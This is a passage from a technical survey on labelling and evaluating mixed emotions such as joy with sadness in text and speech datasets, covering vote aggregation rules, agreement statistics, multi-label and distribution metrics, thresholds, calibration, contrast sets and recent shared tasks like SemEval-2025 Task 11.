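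The experiment suggests that many "Both" answers to short, isolated text mean that it could go either way, even when the instructions forbid that reading. In an earlier set of judgments by 23 people, which Öhman and Mohammad drew on when choosing words, almost half marked "happen" as both positive and negative. They seem more likely to have been thinking of good and bad things that happen than of mixed feelings. A message such as "Well, that's me off to Leeds, then" is ambiguous in the same way, and showing labellers the previous few messages might settle it.

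This doesn't mean that context generally makes mixed feelings disappear. Öhman and Mohammad chose words likely to be sensitive to context and wrote the sentences themselves. Participants always saw the word alone first, and were told to judge the highlighted word, not the mood of the sentence. "I cried at the wedding, and I've never been happier" may make the meaning of "cried" clear and still describe a mixed feeling. The 13.9 per cent therefore doesn't show how many mixed messages would stay mixed if annotators saw more of a conversation.

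More context can also add emotions to an item. An annotator who has just read a sad message may tick sadness for the cheerful one that follows, so the guidelines need to specify whether the label covers the message or the conversation so far. The order of unrelated items affects labels too. Martinez-Lucas, Salman and colleagues (2025), in *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition*, describe how raters unconsciously compare each clip with what they have just heard. Giving each annotator a different random order stops this from shifting everyone's answers in the same direction.

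Clip length also matters for speech. Busso and colleagues kept clips under 11 seconds because emotions can change during a longer turn. *MSP-Conversation* (Martinez-Lucas, Mote and colleagues, 2026) instead had listeners move a joystick between low and high valence while they heard stretches of conversation lasting three to seven minutes. This records when a feeling changes, which helps distinguish a change of mood from a mixture. But the joystick gives only one valence at each moment, so a bittersweet remark still ends up near the middle.

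Annotators can also disagree because they had different evidence. *Stimulus Modality Matters* (2024) reports the votes for one acted clip from the CREMA-D collection. Eight people who only heard it chose neutral four times, anger twice and sadness twice. Eight who only saw the face chose anger four times, sadness twice and neutral twice. Eight who both saw and heard it chose anger six times and sadness twice. Pooling all 24 votes makes the clip 25 per cent neutral, although nobody who had the full recording chose neutral.

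### Combining the answers

The table applies several rules to A and B, and to a third message, C, for which two annotators tick both joy and sadness, and three tick only joy. The third and fourth rules return one emotion and discard any item without a clear winner. The fifth comes from recent work on speech.

| Rule | A: five tick both | B: three joy, two sadness | C: two tick both, three joy |
|---|---|---|---|
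| Each emotion that over half of the annotators ticked | joy, sadness | joy | joy |
| Each emotion that at least two annotators ticked | joy, sadness | joy, sadness | joy, sadness |
| The emotion with over half of all ticks | discarded | joy | joy |
| The emotion with the most ticks | discarded | joy | joy |
| Each emotion with more than 1/6 of all ticks | joy, sadness | joy, sadness | joy, sadness |
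| *Annotators who ticked both* | *5 of 5* | *0 of 5* | *2 of 5* |

The first rule can't create a mixture that nobody reported. If at least three of five people ticked joy and at least three ticked sadness, there are at least six ticks among five people, so at least one person ticked both. But the rule misses C, where two people did report a mixed feeling. The two-annotator rule finds C but also wrongly labels B as mixed.

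Annotators agree completely on message A, yet the two rules that return a single emotion handle it worst. Joy and sadness each have five of the ten ticks, so neither has more than half and neither has the most. Splits like this probably help to explain the large losses of clips in MSP-Podcast. According to *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, requiring more than half of the votes discards 44.81 per cent of clips when raters' votes are for primary emotions, and 92.01 per cent when they are for all the emotions raters heard. Taking the emotion with the most votes discards 19.85 and 33.72 per cent respectively.

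The names given to discarded clips can be misleading. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes* (Halmai and Gosztolya, 2026) reports that MSP-Podcast clips without a clear majority are labelled "mixed". That label covers both A and a clip on which five raters chose five different emotions. In a 2025 contest that used the same collection, such clips had the more accurate label "No Agreement", and the organisers left them out of the test set, according to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025).

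In *Embracing Ambiguity and Subjectivity Using the All-Inclusive Aggregation Rule*, Chou, Wu and colleagues propose keeping every clip. They train on each emotion's share of the votes. For testing, they count an emotion as present if its share passes the threshold from the previous section, one divided by the number of emotions. A deployed system can't skip the clips people find difficult, so a test set without them makes the system look better than it is.

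But the all-inclusive rule treats disagreement as a mixture. One of Chou and colleagues' examples has three votes for anger and two for sadness, the same pattern as B, so the test label becomes both anger and sadness. The threshold is meant to remove emotions that few people chose, but this works only with enough annotators. With eight emotions the threshold is 0.125, so one vote out of five (0.2) passes. The MSP-Podcast clip with votes for neutral, sad, angry and disgust would get all four labels.

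Averaging intensities causes the same problem. Suppose each annotator in B rates the emotion they see at 3 and the other at 0. The averages are 1.8 for joy and 1.2 for sadness, so MIN, the index from the second section, is 1.2. If the team instead calculates MIN for each annotator and then averages the results, it gets 0, because no annotator reported both emotions.

This suggests storing with each item a separate count of the annotators who reported both a pleasant and an unpleasant emotion. The count should use valence rather than exact labels, since one annotator may tick joy and sadness and another pride and grief for the same message. Requiring two such annotators is also safer than requiring one. If annotators accidentally add an opposed emotion 4 per cent of the time, about 18 per cent of messages with five annotators will have at least one accidental mixture, but only about 1.5 per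 cent will have two. B would then go into the dataset as disputed, with its votes attached, and A and C would go in as mixed.

### Keeping the raw answers

Nobody can calculate this count from published labels or vote shares. Halmai and Gosztolya note that MSP-Podcast includes each rater's answers, whereas BIIC-Podcast, a Mandarin collection built to the same design, doesn't. For *SEER* (2025), a benchmark on finding the words that convey an emotion, student workers discussed each passage and labelled it jointly, so there is no record of what each worker first thought.

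Öhman and colleagues recommend keeping every annotator's labels and ratings, anonymous identifiers that stay the same across items, and a marker that separates a skipped item from a "no emotion" answer. One of their three Hemingway annotators shows why the marker matters. This person labelled only 184 of 1,677 passages, and their agreement score with another annotator rose from 0.08 to 0.39 when the researchers used only those passages. The higher score isn't a corrected version of the lower one, because the other two annotators also agreed more on the 184 passages, which were probably easier to judge.

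Raw answers also show whether two emotions occur together or compete. Öhman and colleagues measured this with lift, which is how often two choices coincide divided by how often they would if they were unrelated. When one annotator chose fear for a Hemingway passage, another chose anticipation 1.52 times as often as usual. But each annotator combined the two emotions less often than chance, with lifts of 0.88 and 0.80. So fear and anticipation were mostly competing readings of the same passage. Anger and disgust had a lift above 1 both between the annotators and within each one's answers, so the annotators tended to see those two together.

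The same comparison would work for joy and sadness in any dataset with raw answers. In BRIGHTER's English ratings, individual raters combined happiness and sadness about a third as often as chance would predict (a lift of 0.31). A rule that produces many such combinations from separate people's votes therefore needs checking, although the low rate doesn't justify deleting the combinations that do occur.

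### Reading agreement statistics

Dataset papers usually report how well annotators agreed, corrected for luck. Cohen's kappa, the simplest such measure for two people, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend this measure to more than two annotators.

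Kappa depends heavily on how common a label is. Suppose two people each mark 10 of 100 messages as mixed and agree on five of them. They also agree that 85 are not mixed, so they agree on 90 per cent of the messages. They would agree on 82 per cent by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44. If each had marked half of the messages and they had still agreed on 90 per cent, kappa would be 0.8. Mixed messages are uncommon in most collections, so a low kappa for them is partly a result of their rarity.

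Published agreement between annotators is often low. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23 for MSP-Podcast and 0.48 for IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations. For the Hemingway passages, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness, which is unusable by conventional guidelines. However, *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports that the two most active annotators gave the same first label to 42 per cent of passages and shared at least one label on 62 per cent. Some apparent disagreement comes from people listing overlapping emotions in a different order.

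Raters may also disagree more about how strong an emotion is than about whether it is present. Öhman and colleagues measured these two kinds of disagreement separately in BRIGHTER. Raters were about twice as divided over whether fear was present as over whether anger was, but once they had recognised an emotion, they disagreed about its strength by similar amounts for all six emotions. A team that finds high disagreement should check which kind it has before rewriting its guidelines.

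That leaves three explanations for a split like B's: some annotators made a mistake, the message is ambiguous enough that a careful person could answer either way, or the annotators have settled but different readings. One round of labelling isn't enough to tell these apart, but asking the same people to label some messages again a few weeks later can help. If the same three choose joy and the same two choose sadness, their different readings are settled. If the tally is similar but several people have swapped, they were probably unsure or careless. Careless people also change their answers to easy messages, so the repeated batch should include some easy ones to help separate carelessness from uncertainty.

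The repeat also gives a baseline. Two people who read messages in exactly the same way, with the same doubts and slips, should disagree about as often as one person disagrees with themselves. In a hypothetical case where people change their own answer 20 per cent of the time and differ from one another 45 per cent of the time, the extra 25 points reflect differences between people. People may remember their first answers, which would make the 20 per cent too low and the 25 points too high.

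Öhman and Mohammad came close to running a repeat test with four control words, for which they wrote sentences meant to leave the word's meaning unchanged. Participants changed their answer of positive, negative, both or neither in 19.9 per cent of pairs, and the strongest emotion on the wheel changed in 55.3 per cent. The second showing added a sentence, so these aren't pure repeats, but they suggest that people are much less consistent about fine emotion labels than about valence. A team should therefore run its repeat test with the exact question it uses in its dataset.

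Without such a test, removing annotators who disagree with the others is risky. Martinez-Lucas, Mote and colleagues replaced the ratings of one worker whose answers were noisy and another who agreed poorly with the others. Noise is a good reason to remove someone, but an annotator who often disagrees with the others and is still self-consistent may be the one who notices the second feeling.

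## Scoring predictions so that mixed cases count

Careful labels for mixed messages help only if a system's score depends on them. Most published scores are averages over every message in a test set, and mixed messages are usually a small share of it. So a system can drop one of the two feelings from every mixed message and still score 0.9 or more on most of the usual measures.

### Scores for a set of labels

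Suppose a system chooses from eight emotions, and the reference labels for the Leeds message are joy and sadness. The table shows the scores for four possible outputs.

| Output | Exact match | Hamming loss | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| joy, sadness | 1 | 0/8 = 0 | 2/2 = 1 |
| joy | 0 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| joy, sadness, fear | 0 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| anger | 0 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 0/3 = 0 |

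Exact match is 1 if the whole label set is right and 0 otherwise. Hamming loss is the share of the eight yes/no decisions that are wrong, so lower is better. Jaccard overlap is the number of emotions in both the predicted and correct sets divided by the number in either. Developers average each score over all messages.

Leaving out sadness and adding fear count as equal errors in both exact match and Hamming loss, although only leaving out sadness turns a mixed feeling into a single one. Hamming loss is also low for almost any system, because most emotions are absent from most texts. *Based on Data Balancing and Model Improvement for Multi-Label Sentiment Classification Performance* (2025) describes a model that got about 96.6 per cent of individual label decisions right, a Hamming loss of about 0.034, but got the whole label set right for only about 31 per cent of texts.

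F1 does not count labels that a system correctly leaves out. For one emotion, it is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct labels, FP the number wrongly added and FN the number missed. If a system gets 90 joy labels right, wrongly adds 10 and misses 10, its F1 for joy is 0.90. If it gets 2 fear labels right, wrongly adds none and misses 8, its F1 for fear is 0.33.

- Micro F1 adds up the counts first: 2 × 92 / (2 × 92 + 10 + 18) = 0.87.
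- Macro F1 averages the emotions' scores: (0.90 + 0.33) / 2 = 0.62.

*Addressing Data Imbalance in Transformer-Based Multi-Label Emotion Detection with Weighted Loss* (2025) also describes a weighted F1, in which common emotions count for more. In this example it would be 0.85. Macro F1 is the usual choice when rare emotions matter, because failing on a rare emotion, such as fear here, lowers it a lot.

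### Scores for a distribution

Scoring a system that outputs a label distribution requires measuring how far its weights are from the reference weights. KL divergence, which the section on output formats introduced as a training loss, can also be used for this, but it becomes infinite when the system gives zero weight to an emotion that has any weight in the reference.

Jensen-Shannon distance avoids this by comparing both distributions with their average. If y is the reference, p the prediction and m = (y + p) / 2, then

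JS = √(½ KL(y, m) + ½ KL(p, m))

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) used it as the main measure for comparing models with the answers of 100 annotators per item, because it is symmetric and, with base-2 logarithms, runs from 0 to 1. *SHALA-LLM* (2026) describes it as more stable than KL. Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences, is simpler. The table applies all three to a reference of joy 0.53 and sadness 0.47.

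| Predicted joy and sadness | KL | Jensen-Shannon | Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.37 + 0.37 = 0.74 |
| 1 and 0 | infinite | 0.54 | 0.47 + 0.47 = 0.94 |

All three measures reveal when a system misses a feeling in a single text, but they can also reward vague predictions. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of political tweets, points out that a model predicting close to 0.5 everywhere does well on contested items, because the annotators' votes are also close to 0.5 there. Similarly, a system that splits its weight between joy and sadness for every text would score well on texts that mix the two, and its failure would show only on texts with a single feeling.

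Distances are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Li, Liu and colleagues scored their mixed emotion system with four distances, including KL and Chebyshev distance, which is the largest error on any one emotion. On the DMER recordings, the system's average Chebyshev distance was 0.035, compared with 0.075 for CARAT. If a viewer rated all five positive feelings 3 and all five negative feelings 1, the weights after division by the total would be 0.15 and 0.05. A program that always answers 0.1 for every emotion would then have a Chebyshev distance of only 0.05. None of the four distances measures the share of mixed feelings that a system finds.

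### How averages hide the failure

In a hypothetical test with 1,000 texts and eight emotions, 900 texts have one correct emotion each, and the other 100 have two, joy and sadness. A system gets the 900 right but returns only joy for the 100. Sadness is the single correct emotion for 150 of the 900, a figure needed to calculate macro F1.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard overlap | (900 × 1 + 100 × 0.5) / 1,000 | 0.95 |
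| Exact match | 900 / 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Hamming loss | 100 / 8,000 | 0.0125 |
| Micro F1 | 2 × 1,000 / (2 × 1,000 + 100) | 0.95 |
| Macro F1 | (7 × 1 + 0.75) / 8 | 0.97 |
| Recall of opposed pairs | 0 / 100 | 0 |

Macro F1 doesn't help because sadness isn't rare here. The combination is rare, and none of the first five scores counts it as a target to detect.

Suppose a second system finds 60 of the 100 pairs and returns joy alone for the other 40, but gives a wrong emotion for 72 of the 900 single-label texts. Its exact match is 0.888 and its Jaccard overlap is 0.908. Both scores rank it below the system that never finds a pair, so a team that chose models by these scores would probably end up with one that misses mixed feelings.

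### A test that catches it

The most direct remedy is to score opposed pairs separately. Recall is the share of texts with opposed reference labels that get an opposed prediction, and precision is the share of opposed predictions that are made for such texts. Both are needed, because a program that always predicts "joy, sadness" has a recall of 1 but, in the example, a precision of only 0.10.

A system that returns joy and anger for the Leeds message has detected a mixture but got one of the two emotions wrong. A stricter version of the two scores therefore requires the right emotions as well as the right valences. Some video tests also check which emotion is stronger, using the presence and salience scores described in a later section.

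Small test sets make these scores unreliable. With 100 opposed texts, a recall of 0.60 has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 0.10 either way, and with 25 texts it is about 0.19. Mapping labels between datasets can leave even fewer opposed texts. For datasets with different emotion lists, *Multilingual Multi-Label Emotion Classification at Scale with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports one set of results using only the labels that both lists share. A comment labelled joy and remorse is then labelled only joy if remorse is on just one list, so the opposed texts need to be counted again after each mapping.

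The ordinary scores are more useful when a developer calculates them separately for each combination of labels: positive only, negative only, opposed and neutral. Öhman and Mohammad's polarity lookup had an error rate of 3.5 per cent on clearly polar tweets and 55 per cent on opposed ones, a difference that a single overall figure can hide.

This breakdown needs separate classes for neutral and mixed texts, because if a test has 100 of each and a single class for both, a system that can't tell them apart can score 100 per cent. Öhman and Mohammad also let their learned methods choose the contest's combined neutral-or-mixed class, which contained 395 of the 2,076 tweets. The method that learned a polarity for each exact label set chose it 114 times. Its overall error fell only slightly, from 23.6 to 22.9 per cent, while its error on clearly positive or negative tweets rose from 5.6 to 8.2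 per cent.

#### Abstention and unreadable answers

Systems can also decline to answer. In the 1,000-text example, a system that abstains on all 100 opposed texts gets a perfect score on the rest. The developer therefore has to report coverage, the share of texts that got an answer, for each configuration.

Öhman and Mohammad include a cautious method that abstains more often than the lookup. It answered 88.2 per cent of all tweets and got 18.5 per cent of those wrong, while the lookup answered 92.1 per cent and got 20.0 per cent wrong. Among opposed tweets, the cautious method answered only 15.4 per cent and got 55.3 per cent of those wrong, about the same rate as the lookup. Abstaining more often cut the number of wrong answers on these tweets from about 66 to about 21, but didn't make the remaining answers more reliable.

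Language models also abstain, less obviously, when they give answers that aren't on the list. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* counts such answers as errors instead of dropping them before calculating F1, but notes that some are plausible emotion words, as "bittersweet" would be for the Leeds message. Dropping these answers inflates the score, while marking them all wrong penalises reasonable ones. It is better to write a table of synonyms before the test, with "bittersweet" standing for joy and sadness, and to report how many answers still don't match.

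#### Baselines and a human ceiling

Comparing a system with trivial baselines makes its scores easier to interpret. One useful baseline is the best possible single-label system, which always picks one of the correct emotions. Its scores can be calculated from the test labels alone. In the example, it gets a Jaccard overlap of 0.95 and an exact match of 0.90, so a system that only matches those scores has not shown that it can handle two feelings. Two other useful baselines are always answering with the most common emotion and always answering "joy, sadness".

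A chance baseline estimates how many opposed pairs a system would find by luck. If the system predicts an opposed pair for 120 of the 1,000 texts, placing those predictions at random would put about 12 of them on the 100 opposed texts, for a recall of 0.12 and a precision of 0.10. To test whether the system also names the emotions correctly, a developer can shuffle the labels among its predictions without changing how many labels each prediction has, as Öhman and Mohammad did with annotators' answers.

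Human performance is a realistic upper limit for a system's score. The fairest way to measure it is to leave out one annotator at a time, build the reference labels from the others' answers, and score both the left-out person and the system against those labels. Other comparisons can unfairly favor either the person or the system.

Bommana, Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*, present CHIARO, a test of 1,000 short scenes in which one event pleases one person and upsets another. They report a macro F1 of 93.0 per cent for people and 67.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, which was the best of the seven language models they tested but has since been superseded. However, the two annotators produced the reference labels by settling their disagreements together, so they were scored partly against their own answers. Before that discussion, they had chosen the same positive emotion for 83.9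 per cent of scenes and the same negative emotion for 88.5 per cent. The real gap between people and models is probably nearer 20 points than 26.

In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, the bias is in the opposite direction. A model scored 0.62 on the Hemingway passages, while the two most active annotators scored only 0.38 against each other. However, the model was scored against labels that included every emotion any annotator had chosen, and it had been trained to reproduce them. The annotators were not trying to predict each other's choices.

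The ceiling also needs calculating on the opposed texts alone, since people may agree well on cheerful messages and poorly on bittersweet ones.

### Contrast sets from the Leeds message

A system can get the Leeds message right by spotting "thrilled" and "cried" without working out who felt what. Contrast sets test for this. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, propose making small edits to an existing test item that usually change the correct answer. A system is consistent on the set only if it gets every version right. Models did significantly worse on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25 per cent, across ten datasets that included film reviews and reading comprehension.

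Here is a set for a system that labels the writer's current feelings.

| Edit | Text | Correct labels | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | I got the job in Leeds. I'm thrilled, and I've cried all week about leaving Mum. | joy, sadness | |
| Remove the crying | I got the job in Leeds. I'm thrilled. | joy | Whether the sadness label depends on the crying |
| Remove the thrill | I got the job in Leeds. I've cried all week about leaving Mum. | sadness, perhaps joy | Whether good news is enough for a joy label |
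| Reverse the order | I've cried all week about leaving Mum, and I'm thrilled. I got the job in Leeds. | joy, sadness | Whether the system favours the first or last feeling |
| Two people | I got the job in Leeds. I'm thrilled, and Mum has cried all week about me leaving. | joy | Whether the system attributes feelings to the right person |
| End the sadness | I cried all week about leaving Mum, but that's over. I got the job in Leeds, and I'm thrilled. | joy | Whether it separates past feelings from present ones |
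| Same valence | I got the job in Leeds. I'm thrilled, and so proud of myself. | joy, pride | Whether it treats any two emotions as a mixture |

A system that only spots emotional words would wrongly return both joy and sadness for the two-person version and the one in which the sadness has ended. It could get the other five right, for an accuracy of 71 per cent, but its consistency on this set would be zero. Unlike most contrast items, the reversed version has the same correct answer as the original, but it is still worth including because a model may give too much weight to the end of a long message.

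The two-person edit is a serious test for existing classifiers. Bommana and colleagues ran two classifiers trained on GoEmotions on their scenes. The classifiers scored 76.9 and 79.6 on GoEmotions comments with the same ten emotions, but only 21.4 and 29.0 on the scenes, where guessing among five options would give about 20. Bommana and colleagues attribute the drop to the need to work out each person's emotion. That is probably part of the cause, but they also banned about seventy emotional words and phrases from the scenes, which removed the classifiers' usual clues. The Leeds edit keeps those words and changes only who cried.

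CHIARO also doesn't test the step that matters most for opposed feelings, which is working out who is pleased and who is upset, because the five emotions models chose from for each person were either all positive or all negative.

Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's designers write the edits themselves, without checking them against a model, because checking would bias the set towards that model's weaknesses. They estimate that one person can produce 1,000 items in about a week. Annotators should still label the edited items, because the writer of an edit may be wrong about its effect. For example, readers may well disagree about whether someone who got a job and cried all week is also happy. Failing a contrast set shows that the system doesn't handle the distinction, but passing shows only that it handled these particular edits.

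### Thresholds and calibration

All the scores for label sets depend on the threshold above which an emotion counts as present. Suppose a system always scores the stronger feeling highly. With a threshold of 0.5, it also detects the weaker feeling in 20 of the 100 opposed texts, and it wrongly detects an opposed emotion in 5 of the 900 single-label texts. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises those counts to 70 and 50.

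| Threshold | Recall of pairs | Precision of pairs | Jaccard overlap | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20/100 = 0.20 | 20/25 = 0.80 | 0.958 | 0.915 |
| 0.3 | 70/100 = 0.70 | 70/120 = 0.58 | 0.960 | 0.920 |

Lowering the threshold more than triples the number of mixed feelings found but barely changes the general scores. A developer who tunes the threshold on Jaccard overlap would have almost no reason to prefer either value.

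*Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) compares four ways of setting thresholds for a related task, finding the values expressed in a sentence. They are a fixed 0.5, a single threshold that maximises macro F1, a separate threshold that maximises F1 for each label, and a threshold at which the classifier applies each label as often as annotators did. The last suits reports on large numbers of messages, because false and missed labels cancel out in the count. But matching how often joy and sadness each appear doesn't ensure the right figure for how often they appear together, so a team reporting how many messages are mixed has to check that figure directly.

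The best threshold varies between tasks and models. *Emo Pillars* (2025) tried every value from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01 and found that the best one depended on the task. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, it was 0.35 for a model trained on yes/no labels and 0.10 for one trained on vote shares. A low threshold makes sense for the vote-share model because there were at most three annotators, so an emotion that one person chose has a vote share of about a third, yet the reference counts it as present. The search started at 0.10, so the best value for that model may be lower still. The yes/no model had a higher macro F1 (0.62 against 0.59), while the vote-share model's outputs were closer to the annotators' votes. Both results come from a single training run, so the small F1 difference may be chance.

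Threshold-free scores such as AUC, the measure behind diagnosticity in the section on auditing, avoid the problem. *Multilingual Multi-Label Emotion Classification at Scale with Synthetic Data* adds such scores because F1 isn't comparable between a model that accepts every emotion above a threshold and one that always picks the top emotion. To score mixed feelings, a developer can take the highest positive and highest negative output for each text and rank the texts by the smaller of the two, as in the MIN index. The AUC is then the probability that a randomly chosen opposed text ranks above a randomly chosen text of another kind.

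Calibration measures whether a model's outputs can serve as probabilities. A model is well calibrated for sadness if, for example, about 80 per cent of the texts it scores at 0.8 are sad. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by score and averages the gap between each group's scores and its accuracy. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) rejects it for tasks on which people disagree, because it uses only the top label. If one model gives the Leeds message 0.52 for happiness and 0.41 for sadness, and another gives it 0.52 for happiness and 0.41 for disgust, both have the same calibration error on that message.

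Checking each emotion separately fixes this but doesn't cover pairs. As with the ambiguous message "Well, that's me off to Leeds, then", a model could be right about each emotion but wrong about how often they occur together, so a system that outputs a probability for the pair needs a separate calibration check on it. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a program that gives each of the 1,000 texts a 10 per cent chance of being mixed is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones are mixed.

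### Shared tasks on disagreement

Some contests already score systems against the full spread of annotators' answers. The best known is Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi). Its 2023 edition, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), used cross-entropy and F1. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which replaced these with distance measures and attracted 15 teams.

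The 2025 contest had two tasks. In one, systems predicted the distribution of answers to each item. For example, four people rated how sarcastic it was to answer Steve's "hi!" with "hi", on a scale from 1 to 6. Two chose 1, one chose 2 and one chose 3, so the target was 0.5 for 1, 0.25 for 2 and 0.25 for 3. In the other task, systems predicted what each named annotator would answer.

For rating scales, the organisers used Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the amount of probability that has to move by how far it moves. If everyone chose 2, a prediction of 3 is off by 1 and a prediction of 6 is off by 4, while Manhattan distance would be 2 in both cases. Wasserstein distance would suit emotion intensities, where mistaking faint sadness for moderate sadness matters less than mistaking it for despair.

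The contest also shows why trivial baselines are worth including. On irony, always predicting the most frequent distribution gave a Manhattan distance of 0.518. The winner reached 0.422, but two teams did worse than the baseline. When teams predicted individual annotators' answers on irony, only the winning team did significantly better than always giving the most common answer.

None of this yet tests mixed feelings, because the four datasets cover sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another, not emotion. A more basic problem, which also affects vote shares in labelling, is that joy and sadness can each get half the votes in two very different cases. Half the annotators may tick both emotions and the rest nothing, or half may tick only joy and the other half only sadness.

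The scoring for the sentence-inference dataset doesn't solve this, even though annotators could choose several labels. Leonardelli and colleagues say that their adapted distance also captures how labels occur together, but the formula compares the votes for each label separately and then averages the results. A prediction of 0.5 for joy and 0.5 for sadness would therefore be perfect in both of the cases above.

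Predicting individual annotators is more promising, because the target keeps each person's whole answer. On a dataset where annotators tick every emotion that applies, a system could predict each annotator's set of labels. The organisers could then compare the predicted and actual shares of annotators who ticked both a positive and a negative emotion. The three best teams in 2025 calculated their distributions from predictions of individual annotators. But every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well systems would predict a new annotator.

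### What to report

A developer who says that a system handles mixed feelings should report:

- the number of opposed texts in the test set after all filtering and mapping, and the aggregation rule behind their labels
- precision and recall on opposed pairs, by valence and by exact emotion, with margins of error
- the general scores for each configuration of labels as well as overall
- a table of errors in which mixed and neutral are separate classes
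- coverage for each configuration, including how many answers didn't match the label list
- the scores of the best possible single-label system, a system that always predicts a pair, and shuffled predictions
- a human ceiling from left-out annotators, with a separate figure for opposed texts
- accuracy and consistency on contrast sets
- the thresholds, the data used to choose them, and calibration for single emotions and for pairs

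## Testing language models on written feelings

Several recent tests measure how well language models identify the emotions expressed in a written text, and some allow any number of emotions per text. Their headline scores don't count opposed pairs of emotions separately, so readers have to work out from the labels how much a score depends on mixed feelings. In the largest of these tests, the score hardly depends on them.

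### SemEval-2025 Task 11

*SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest that Xue and colleagues entered. More than 700 people registered, and 93 teams published descriptions of their systems. The data cover 32 languages and come mostly from *BRIGHTER*. One track asked teams to identify which emotions were present (28 languages), another asked how strong they were, and a third asked teams to label text in a language without using any training data in that language.

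Annotators selected every emotion they thought the speaker might have felt from a list of anger, sadness, fear, disgust, joy and surprise, and rated each one from 1 to 3. Joy is the only positive emotion on the list, so any combination of positive and negative emotions must include it. The English data also leave out disgust, so the only opposed pairs in English are joy with anger, joy with fear and joy with sadness. A speaker who is both grateful and furious can be labelled only as joyful and angry.

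An emotion counts as present if at least two annotators chose it and its average rating is above 0.5, with a 0 for each annotator who didn't choose it. Like the GoEmotions filter, this rule can label a sentence with two emotions because annotators disagreed, but here the result also depends on their ratings. If three of five annotators see only joy and the other two rate sadness 1, sadness averages 0.4 and the label is joy. If those two rate sadness 2, it averages 0.8 and the label is joy and sadness. Many of the datasets have three annotators per sentence, so two ratings of 1 are enough. Tatar has two, so both have to choose an emotion for it to count. The number of annotators therefore affects how many sentences get two emotions.

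The table gives the best macro F1 in each of eight languages, next to the score of RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model that the organisers trained for comparison.

| Language | Best system | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.926 | 0.855 |
| Russian | 0.901 | 0.838 |
| Marathi | 0.884 | 0.822 |
| Tatar | 0.846 | 0.539 |
| English | 0.823 | 0.708 |
| Chinese | 0.709 | 0.531 |
| Swahili | 0.386 | 0.227 |
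| Emakhuwa | 0.325 | 0.121 |

Hindi, Marathi and Tatar have three of the five highest scores in the contest, and they are also the languages with the fewest mixtures. According to *BRIGHTER*, every Tatar sentence has a single label, as do about 80 per cent of the Hindi test sentences and 70 per cent of the Marathi ones. Having few mixtures is one reason these languages are easy. Another is that annotators made up most of the Hindi sentences, and many of the Marathi ones, to express an emotion on a given topic, which probably made the emotion plainer than in a post from Reddit or Weibo.

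A rough calculation for English shows that a system can miss opposed pairs of emotions and lose little macro F1, the score the organisers used to rank systems on which emotions were present. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DUT_IR at SemEval-2025 Task 11*, report that 674 of the 2,768 English training sentences are labelled with joy and 878 with sadness. If the two were unrelated, about 214 sentences would have both. Öhman and colleagues found that individual English raters combined them about 0.31 times as often as chance, and at that rate about 66 sentences would have both. A system that returned only joy for those 66 and got everything else right would have an F1 of 0.96 for sadness and a macro F1 of 0.992 over the five emotions. The loss of 0.008 is smaller than the gap between second and third place in English (0.822 and 0.812).

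Some of the leading methods also take fairly little care in deciding whether a second feeling is present. The team that came first in 20 of the 28 languages combined the answers of five language models. Liu and colleagues, who came third in English, had four models vote on each emotion separately. They reran the models if the vote was tied, and chose at random if it was still tied. So if all four models found joy in the Leeds message and two found sadness, a random choice could decide whether the output included both feelings.

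Models did much worse without training on the contest data. The BRIGHTER team gave five large models eight examples each and asked for the emotions in each test sentence. The best English score was 0.656, and the best average over 28 languages was 0.497. Rewording the prompt changed one model's English score from 0.621 to 0.663. One model scored above 0.9 when the researchers looked at eight of its answers instead of one and apparently counted the best. It could evidently produce the right label set for most sentences, but a deployed system has no reference labels for choosing the best answer.

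The organisers released each annotator's ratings, so any team can count the opposed sentences and score its own predictions on them. They also warn that systems built on these data may be unreliable for individual messages and shouldn't guide critical decisions, such as those about someone's health, without expert supervision.

### Scenes with several emotions

The contest sentences are mostly short, and many name the feeling outright. *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (Kotaprolu, Maharaj and colleagues, 2026) introduces EmoScene, a set of 4,731 scenes averaging 82 words, intended as a harder test. GPT-4o wrote the scenes from a database of emotional events, with instructions to convey feelings through actions and never name them. In one scene, Pamela finds an old photograph of herself with Jason. Her heart skips a beat, her palms go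 clammy, and she chuckles and sends him the photograph. The correct labels are joy, surprise and trust.

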